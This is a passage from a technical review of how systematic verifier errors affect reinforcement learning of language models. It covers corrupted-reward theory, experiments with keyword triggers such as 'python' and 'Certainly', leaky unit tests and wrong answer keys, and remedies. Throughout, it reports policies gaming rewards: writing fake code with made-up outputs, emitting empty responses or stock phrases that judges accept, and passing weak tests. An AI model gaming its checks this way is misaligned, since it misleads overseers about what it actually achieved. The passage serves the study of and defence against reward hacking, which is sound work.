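so the pass rate exceeds 1 − ρ⁻ only when J is negative. In the example, a trainer who knew that the verifier still rejected 10% of correct answers could stop when the pass rate reached 90%. But the pass rate creeps from 90% to only 91% between t = 6.6 and t = 10, which is easy to miss in noisy data. It might also pass 90% for a good reason, if the policy had learned to write correct answers in more recognizable forms. And if the verifier never rejects correct answers, the pass rate can't exceed 1 − ρ⁻, so there is no warning at all.

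A KL penalty can stop the policy before the decline. The earlier formula for the optimum under a penalty of weight β has a factor of exp(α/β), so the optimal policy matches the row of the table at t = 1/β. The optimum is most accurate when β is about 0.15. Its accuracy falls to 73% at β = 0.05 and to below 0.1% at β = 0.01, a typical value in the experiments described earlier. With constant error rates and a positive J, a weaker penalty always gave a more accurate optimum.

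### Why correcting the verdicts doesn't help

Any correction that depends only on the verdict gives every accepted response one reward and every rejected response another, so it can be written as r̂ = a r̃ + b, with constants a and b. The backward correction has this form, with a = 1/J and b = −ρ⁺/J.

The average corrected reward for response y is aα(y) + b. If a is positive, this increases with α(y), so the correction can't change how responses rank by average reward. It can't change how policies rank either, because a policy's average reward goes from μ to aμ + b. The gradient becomes a∇μ, so training follows the same path at a different speed.

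If the trainer measures the rates before training and keeps them fixed, the correction multiplies the speed by 1/0.8875, or 1.13. Accuracy then peaks at t = 5.8 instead of 6.6 and falls back to 50% at t = 26.6 instead of 30. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the correction lowers the optimal accuracy from 73% to 68%, because it effectively weakens the penalty. The forward correction has a = 1, so it changes neither the path nor the speed.

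A negative a would reverse the preference, but it would then favour the plain wrong answers, which the verifier rejects most often. The verifier accepts correct answers more often than these but less often than the other kind of wrong answer, so no choice of a and b ranks correct answers highest.

Updating the rates throughout training seems like an obvious improvement. The correction then multiplies the speed by 1/J, using the current J, and accuracy follows

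dp/dt = J p(1 − p)/J = p(1 − p)

This is exactly how accuracy would grow under a perfect verifier, so for a while the correction seems to work perfectly. But the policy still follows the path in the table and reaches the peak at t = 3.6. As J approaches zero, the correction multiplies the gradient by more and more (by 100 when J is 0.01), and at J = 0 it divides by zero.

Just past that point J is negative, so the correction changes sign and pushes the policy back towards the peak. With exact rates and infinitely small steps, the policy would stay there. In real training the steps would be huge, and a small error in estimating J could give them the wrong sign. Current average rates still help in deciding when to stop, but they can't raise accuracy above 90.3%, the peak of uncorrected training.

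### What would be enough

The backward correction works if the trainer knows the error rates for each kind of response and can recognize the kinds without knowing which answers are correct. For responses without the trigger, ρ⁺ is 0 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, so an accepted response should score 1/0.9 and a rejected one 0. Responses with the trigger always pass, so their verdicts contain no information about whether they are correct. If all of them are wrong, as in the example, the trainer can score them 0. If some are correct, the trainer needs true labels for that kind of response. It may need only a few, because triggered responses make up only 1% of responses at first and their share shrinks once they stop earning undeserved rewards.

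The trigger is hard to find. A random calibration set of 1,000 responses would include about ten that contain it. Someone counting errors would see about ten false positives among 800 wrong responses and might reasonably conclude that the verifier was excellent.

Random checks can work even if nobody has found the trigger. Suppose the trainer replaces the verdict with the true label on a randomly chosen share c of all responses. Triggered responses then earn 1 − c on average, and correct ones earn 0.9 + 0.1c. Correct answers come out ahead if

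c > ρ⁻ / (1 + ρ⁻)

which is about 9% here. If ρ⁻ were 0.4, it would be 29%. Just above the threshold, correct answers win only slowly, but triggered responses no longer gain on them. Unlike a correction to the verdict, these checks add new information about correctness.

### The theory of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covered this problem before RLVR. In its setup, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each one. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In RLVR, a response to a prompt corresponds to a state, and the probability that the verifier accepts the response corresponds to the observed reward.

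Their first result is that learning the true reward is impossible if the corruption can take any form. For any world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a possible second world in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption differs in just the way needed to produce the same observations. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

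Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their argument resembles the earlier argument that we can't determine the sign of J by comparing verifiers.

Regret can be high even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, most states have fairly high true rewards, and the agent can move freely between states. They test an agent that maximizes observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. For both, they construct a set of worlds in which the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is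 99% of the maximum reward. Both agents fail because they can observe a state's reward only from that state, so nothing ever contradicts a corrupt state's high reward.

The agent can avoid this problem by getting evidence about each state from somewhere else. It can learn the true rewards if it can observe every state either from a place known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote is always right. For RLVR, the first condition corresponds to trusted labels and the second to a panel of verifiers. Three verifiers would be enough if at most one of them was wrong about any given response. Language-model judges are unlikely to meet this condition because they share many of their mistakes.

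Everitt and colleagues also note that their negative results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because one can then define an uncorrupted reward. The error rates for each kind of response provide such a relation, but the average rates alone don't.

When no better evidence is available, they propose quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. Under their assumptions, if a share s of the states is corrupt, the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². This bound is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt.

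They tested the idea in a small grid world much like the three-response example. Good tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles, a standard Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilizing agents earned true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, because quantilization needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones. Results varied widely between runs, even with four good tiles.

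Something similar works in the three-response example. Suppose the trainer collects the starting policy's accepted responses and trains a new policy to imitate them. Correct answers make up 18 of every 19 accepted responses, so the new policy is 94.7% accurate, which is higher than the peak accuracy under reinforcement learning. The trigger passes only slightly more often than a correct answer, so one round of selection barely raises its share relative to correct answers. Repeated rounds compound this advantage, and after 28 of them accuracy would fall to about 50%.

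All of this assumes that the corruption in each state is fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case in which the agent's actions can change it, as when a policy can rewrite the tests that score its programs. α then changes, so even exact error rates for each kind of response become outdated.

### Which errors attract the policy?

Many systematic errors do little damage, and some can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by whether they draw probability away from the best responses during policy-gradient training. They compare a true reward, which may take intermediate values, with the imperfect reward used in training:

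| Error in the training reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training favours the wrong response |
| A bad response that is more common than the best one scores above average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A response scores below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless it is one of the best responses |
| A response with a very low initial probability gets the wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
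| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one scores low | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The trigger belongs in the first row, because it passes more often than a correct answer. The third row helps in judging a verifier's other mistakes. The initial pass rate in the example is 19%, so a kind of wrong answer that passed 10% of the time would lose share from the start. It would keep losing share, because the pass rate never falls.

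The fourth row has an explicit but very conservative bound, under which the tolerable initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. If the 1% trigger were the verifier's only error, and assuming that the kinds of response share no parameters, the bound would guarantee that the trained policy stays within 10 percentage points of the one trained on true rewards, but only until about t = 0.3.

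The beneficial case can arise only when a response can be partly right, because it requires a mediocre response whose true reward lies between the average and the best. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best response is rare enough compared with a mediocre one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre response as low as possible removes this delay. If the best response has initial probability π₀, the time to reach it is at least order π₀^(−14/13) when the mediocre response keeps its true reward, and at most order π₀^(−1) when it gets the lowest score. As π₀ shrinks, the difference between these times can grow without limit, but their guaranteed ratio grows very slowly.

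The same effect can protect a policy from a trigger. In their model, ordinary gradient steps change a response's logit at a rate of x(α − μ), where x is the response's current probability. Replicator dynamics leaves out the factor x, so rare responses spread much faster. If each kind of response in the three-response example has its own logit and training uses ordinary gradient steps, correct answers take over first and accuracy rises above 99.9%. The trigger still takes over eventually, but it overtakes correct answers after about 20,000 units of time instead of 30. Correct answers correspond to the mediocre response here because they are common and pass 90% of the time, while the rare trigger has the highest score.

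Neither figure is a forecast for a language model, because its parameters are shared across prompts, and a phrase that earns a reward on one prompt can become more likely on many others. Such links matter even in Shang and colleagues' simple model. If the mediocre and best responses have features that point in opposing directions, learning one makes the other less likely, and the policy may never reach the best response. The mediocre response may not interfere at all if the features are similar.

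Their experiments partly support the classification. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, using either partial credit (half a point for each instruction) or an all-or-nothing reward (one point only for following both). When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. But in some cases with a similar imbalance, it learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward, so the initial probabilities alone don't determine the outcome.

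They also tested whether the classification helps choose a reward model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, counts how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Their version ignores a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training shouldn't make such a response more likely. Across 13 reward models and four language models, their version usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

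## Which systematic errors harm training, and which do not?

Systematic errors do the most damage when they reward a habit that the policy can repeat across problems. False negatives of this kind usually just delay learning, because the policy learns to avoid them, while false positives can stop learning early or destroy abilities the policy already had. Errors tied to single problems, such as a weak test suite or a wrong answer key, can cause anything from no measurable loss of accuracy to a policy that is worse than before training.

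### Delay, plateau and collapse in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues added known errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. Because a program can compute the right answer, they could track the true accuracy and both error rates throughout training.

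The table gives the accuracy of the trained models in percent. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false positives, ρ⁺ = 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false negatives, ρ⁻ = 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
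| Rejects correct answers that don't contain one | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. Random errors and systematic false negatives both had this effect, although the gap was still large for OLMo with random false negatives, which finished 13.5 points behind. That run may have needed more steps.

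Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a long delay. Its false-negative rate started near 1 and fell once the policies found ways to pass. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but a trainer would not want either habit. However, if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, changing the format doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing from that subject.

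In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response passed by about step 50, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The "Certainly" run stalled for the same reason. Once the policy had learned to put the word in front of its mostly sound reasoning, being correct more often did not increase its reward. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen still solved 90.0% of problems after training on the "Certainly" verifier, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

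The "python" run collapsed. The policy learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an output block with a made-up number.

These patterns held across three seeds, in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, and largely under Dr. GRPO. One exception was an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python", so the error had no effect on it.

### Collapse without a negative J

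The two keyword verifiers never reject a correct answer, so ρ⁻ is zero and J, which equals 1 − ρ⁺, can't be negative. Under the replicator dynamics of the previous section, accuracy would never fall with such a verifier, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

That model gives every complete response its own probability, but a language model writes one word at a time and commits to a style early on. Suppose it starts by writing code in 10% of its responses and working by hand in the rest. The code is right 2% of the time and the work by hand 22% of the time. The verifier accepts all of the code but only 22% of the work by hand, so training favours code. Training also improves the work by hand, but unless that becomes almost perfect first, the policy switches to code. Every response then passes, so the policy gets no signal to improve its code, and accuracy stays near 2%.

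If the favoured style had been right 64% of the time, accuracy would have plateaued at 64% through the same process. In the gradient of the pass rate, the term that rewards a higher ρ⁺ has outweighed the term that rewards accuracy, even though J is positive.

This account also predicts that if the verifier accepts "python" responses with probability 0.8, working by hand earns more reward once it is right more than 80% of the time. In the experiment, learning was much slower at this setting but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about step 100. With a probability of 0.5, the policies didn't exploit the trigger at all and learned almost as fast as in the clean run.

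### Can we tell in advance which triggers are dangerous?

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. In a group with two correct responses (advantage +1) and two wrong ones (−1), a trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the correct responses and 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong response.

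They then looked for three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each of 51 phrases, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted every response containing it. Four of the results illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
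| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that were associated with correct work led to plateaus. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to copy the prompt repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less common, and it disappeared.

Gupta and Joshi describe the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues present the two as separate factors, and the examples show why a product wouldn't work. The products, in the order of the table, are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, but −0.008 gives the best result and −0.017 the worst. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates which kind of harm to expect. The initial frequency matters most when the sign is negative, because it determines whether the trigger spreads or disappears.

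The disappearance of "let me verify" is still surprising, because the verifier accepted every response that contained it. Egashira and colleagues attribute it to the true reward not reinforcing the phrase, but the policy was trained on the verifier's reward, not the true reward. A more likely reason is that correct responses without the phrase were much more common, so the policy adopted their style.

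To use the predictor, someone must already suspect the trigger and know which responses are correct. The 51 phrases cover only a narrow range of frequencies, so "rare" here means about one response in 20.

A verifier's initial error rates poorly predict how much its errors will harm training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial ρ⁺, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming at the middle of the accepted range. The middle is the right answer when the range is symmetric, but a wrong number when the range is one-sided, because the right answer then lies at the edge.

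### How often is a true verifier needed?

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on one step in ten, a run that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. The collapsing run still collapsed, slightly more slowly, and preventing that required the perfect verifier on every second step.

We can compare this with the trigger that works part of the time. If the perfect verifier scores one step in ten, a wrong response with the trigger passes 90% of the time over the whole run. If it scores every second step, such a response passes 50% of the time. Across the two experiments, the policy collapsed when these responses passed 90% of the time, partly recovered at 80% and did well at 50%.

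If the faulty verifier never rejects correct answers, any amount of checking should in principle be enough eventually. But a policy's correct answers can become too rare to learn from before the checks take effect. At an accuracy of 0.6%, about 98% of groups of four contain no correct response. Even a perfect verifier gives every response in such a group the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it.

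Despite the checks, the policy kept using the trigger in most runs and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so it gave no training signal and the policy learned only from the perfect verifier.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

If a verifier wrongly rewards answers that contain a certain keyword, the policy can use that keyword on every problem. A weak test suite accepts certain wrong programs for only one task, which gives the policy much less to generalize from.

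*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures the effect of such errors in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analyses were preregistered. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, for 400 steps with five seeds. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task instead.

The runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the runs with extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks, the runs with extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The interval is well within the 1.5-point margin set in advance, even though the held-out tasks were scored with the extra tests, which should favour the policies trained on them.

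However, the policies improved little in either set of runs. Held-out accuracy rose by about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points, the study's upper bound, would be roughly a third of the gain. Although the experiment rules out a large absolute loss, the loss could still be substantial relative to the gain.

The policy also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The human adjudication described earlier found that about half of these programs were truly wrong. Replicator dynamics predicts that their share would stay roughly constant, since correct programs and wrong ones that always pass grow at the same rate.

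ρ⁺ can change even when wrong programs make up a constant share of accepted programs. If accuracy rises from 45% to 50% and wrong programs remain 15% of those accepted, ρ⁺ rises from 14% to 18%, because there are fewer wrong programs in total.

The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 of them were different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single trick. It did have opportunities to learn one, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive and all of the positive advantage went to wrong code.

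Two other small models gave similar results, and doubling the training to 800 steps revealed no growth in false positives. For one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the longer test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs are short. A larger model might still find a general exploit, as might a model trained on longer tasks with more ways to pass without solving them.

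### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong reference answer also affects only one problem, but it makes the verifier reject every correct response to that problem. Zhu and Kang studied a particularly harmful kind, reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. They collected apparently wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to competition-style problems, removed those that turned out to be right, and kept the remaining 12,769.

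Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew. It was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were. With only wrong references, the average training reward was 149% higher than with clean ones, because the policy already tended to give those answers. Judging by reward alone would therefore have favored the corrupted data. The trained policy also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts.

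They then tried five modifications of GRPO with half of the references wrong, including the forward correction with its noise rate set to the true share of wrong references. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data.

The forward correction only changes the baseline, so it can't change which answer the policy learns to give. Suppose the reference answer for a problem is wrong and matches a common mistake. Of eight responses, three make that mistake, two are correct and three are wrong in other ways. The verifier accepts the three that match the reference and rejects the rest, including the two correct ones.

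| Weights | Mistake in the key | Correct | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean as baseline | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Forward correction, ρ⁻ = 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Forward correction, ρ⁻ = 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward correction, ρ⁺ = 0.5 and ρ⁻ = 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The second row uses the average share of wrong references, as Zhu and Kang did. The false-negative rate differs from this share because it also depends on how often the policy is right on the affected problems. But with the problem's own false-negative rate, used in the third row, the correction still rewards the mistake in the answer key.

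The last row uses both of the problem's own error rates. It penalizes the mistake but rewards correct responses and other mistakes equally, because when the key is wrong, the verdicts don't distinguish the right answer from the remaining wrong ones.

Zhu and Kang found that human errors in the training data caused similar losses. They examined 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that were wrong. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version than on the original. The forward correction again gave no consistent gain when models trained on the original, and it made one model clearly worse.

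### Wrong answers that the policy can and can't give

A wrong reference does less harm if the policy never gives that answer. Yang and colleagues ran the 800-problem experiment described earlier with both active references, which the policy can produce, and inactive ones. The next table shows the average scores, in percent, on the six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before training.

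| Share of wrong references | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active references were worse than inactive ones at every level, but by less than two points between 30% and 70%. With 90% of the references inactive, the policy could learn from only about 80 problems, yet it still gained 11 points. A small number of usable problems evidently provided much of the improvement, which explains why the scores can stay so high.

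When 90% of the references were wrong, active references left the policy performing worse than before training. They also did more harm than inactive references outside mathematics. When half of the references were wrong, the policy averaged 49.1% on three general benchmarks with active references and 57.2% with inactive ones.

Yang and colleagues made the active references by inserting whichever wrong answers the policy was giving at the time. The errors in a real answer key don't change with the policy's answers, so this is a harsher test than most datasets would provide. This difference may help explain why Zhu and Kang's policy, trained on only wrong references, still did slightly better on its first attempt than the untrained model.

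### Mistakes that come in groups of eight

Xin measured whether a checker's errors are independent within a GRPO group, using 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight responses are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

The answer's form is one plausible cause. All eight responses to a problem may end in an interval or a square root, and a checker that can't parse one of these answers will probably fail on the others. The correlation was 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots, but close to zero for answers with units.

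Differences in prompt difficulty could produce the same correlation without any such dependence. Suppose a checker makes errors on 69% of responses to half of the prompts and on none of the responses to the other half. Pooling the prompts gives a correlation of 0.53, even if the errors on each prompt are independent. Xin therefore doesn't claim that errors on a given prompt are dependent. Xin also calculated the correlation from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without human labels, so it may partly reflect whether the policy solved the problem.

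Xin didn't train a policy, so the consequences for learning are uncertain. An error that affects all eight responses often leaves their rewards equal, which wastes the group but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. Flips of whole groups did little harm for a related reason, although those flips were redrawn on each pass, and a real checker repeats its mistakes. Xin also compared four configurations of the checker on the same responses, and changing the configuration altered the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. This is reassuring, but it doesn't count mistakes that all four configurations share.

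### Error rates that move during training

Most published error rates are measured on a fixed set of responses. There is evidence that these rates change as the model producing the responses improves, but little of it comes from RLVR with reference answers. The rise in ρ⁺ from 0.32 to 0.83 mentioned earlier comes from comparing different generators outside reinforcement learning, with a verifier that had no reference answer. It shows that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, but not how fast ρ⁺ would rise during training.

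A rule-based checker's false-negative rate, ρ⁻, can be higher for stronger models and still fall during training. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, which Xin attributes to those models' more varied formatting. But when Egashira and colleagues trained a policy against a checker that tended to reject correct answers in certain formats, the policy learned to avoid those formats and ρ⁻ fell. A trainer can't assume that either error rate will rise or that it will fall.

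Gupta and Joshi also cite measurements from training runs without a trusted reference answer. In one, a weak judge scored medical responses against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly counted as met, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. Another run used the policy's own majority answer as the reference. Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

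A policy changes most sharply when it finds a response that a model judge always accepts. The survey describes a run in which about 94% of outputs became a stock opening phrase with no solution. In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the behavior was established within about 170 steps. Like the "python" trigger, these responses pass and are always wrong. An untrained policy rarely writes an empty response, so whether a run samples enough of them to start the collapse may be a matter of chance.

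Some model judges are harder to exploit than others. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge that wrote out its reasoning, but not one that only classified answers as right or wrong.

### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

A remedy that works for one kind of error may do nothing for another:

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
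| Forward correction | False negatives that depend on format | 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it | Gupta and Joshi |
| Forward correction | Wrong references | No consistent gain | Zhu and Kang |
| Small model rechecks rejections | Natural false negatives | Gain of 2.6–2.8 points | Gupta and Joshi |
| Correcting the references | Human errors in database queries | Gain of 5.7–12.1 points | Zhu and Kang |
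| Replacing references with the policy's majority answer | Active and inactive wrong references | Average gain of 3.6–3.9 points | Yang and colleagues |
| More unit tests | Wrong programs that pass | Removes 8.37 points of false reward, held-out gain of 0.20 | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* |
| Perfect verifier on some steps | Keywords and approximate answers | One step in ten cures plateaus, one in two prevents collapse | Egashira and colleagues |
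| Retraining the judge on known exploits | False positives that the policy discovered | Prevented all eight collapses | Gupta and Joshi |

The remedies that help with wrong references replace them. Correcting them by hand worked best, but it took two people per example. Yang and colleagues avoid this manual work by using the policy's most common answer as the new reference, if that answer's share has been growing and it was also the most common answer in earlier passes. With half of the references active and wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9%.

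The method works because training on problems with correct references also improves the policy on problems with incorrect ones. In this test, more than 90% of the answers it selected were right. But the supporting theory assumes that the policy initially gives the right answer more often than the incorrect reference answer. References taken from a model's own habitual mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang, could easily violate that assumption, and the method would then confirm the mistake.

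For unit tests, a check that takes little compute can show before training which tasks are likely to produce false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among programs accepted during training. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The check requires a second, stricter set of tests, but only for measurement.

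Exploitable false positives are the hardest to guard against, because the policy can still find new ones after the known ones are fixed. In the experiment with the retrained judge, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. When the researchers then searched for new exploits, the judge still accepted 9% to 31% of them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.
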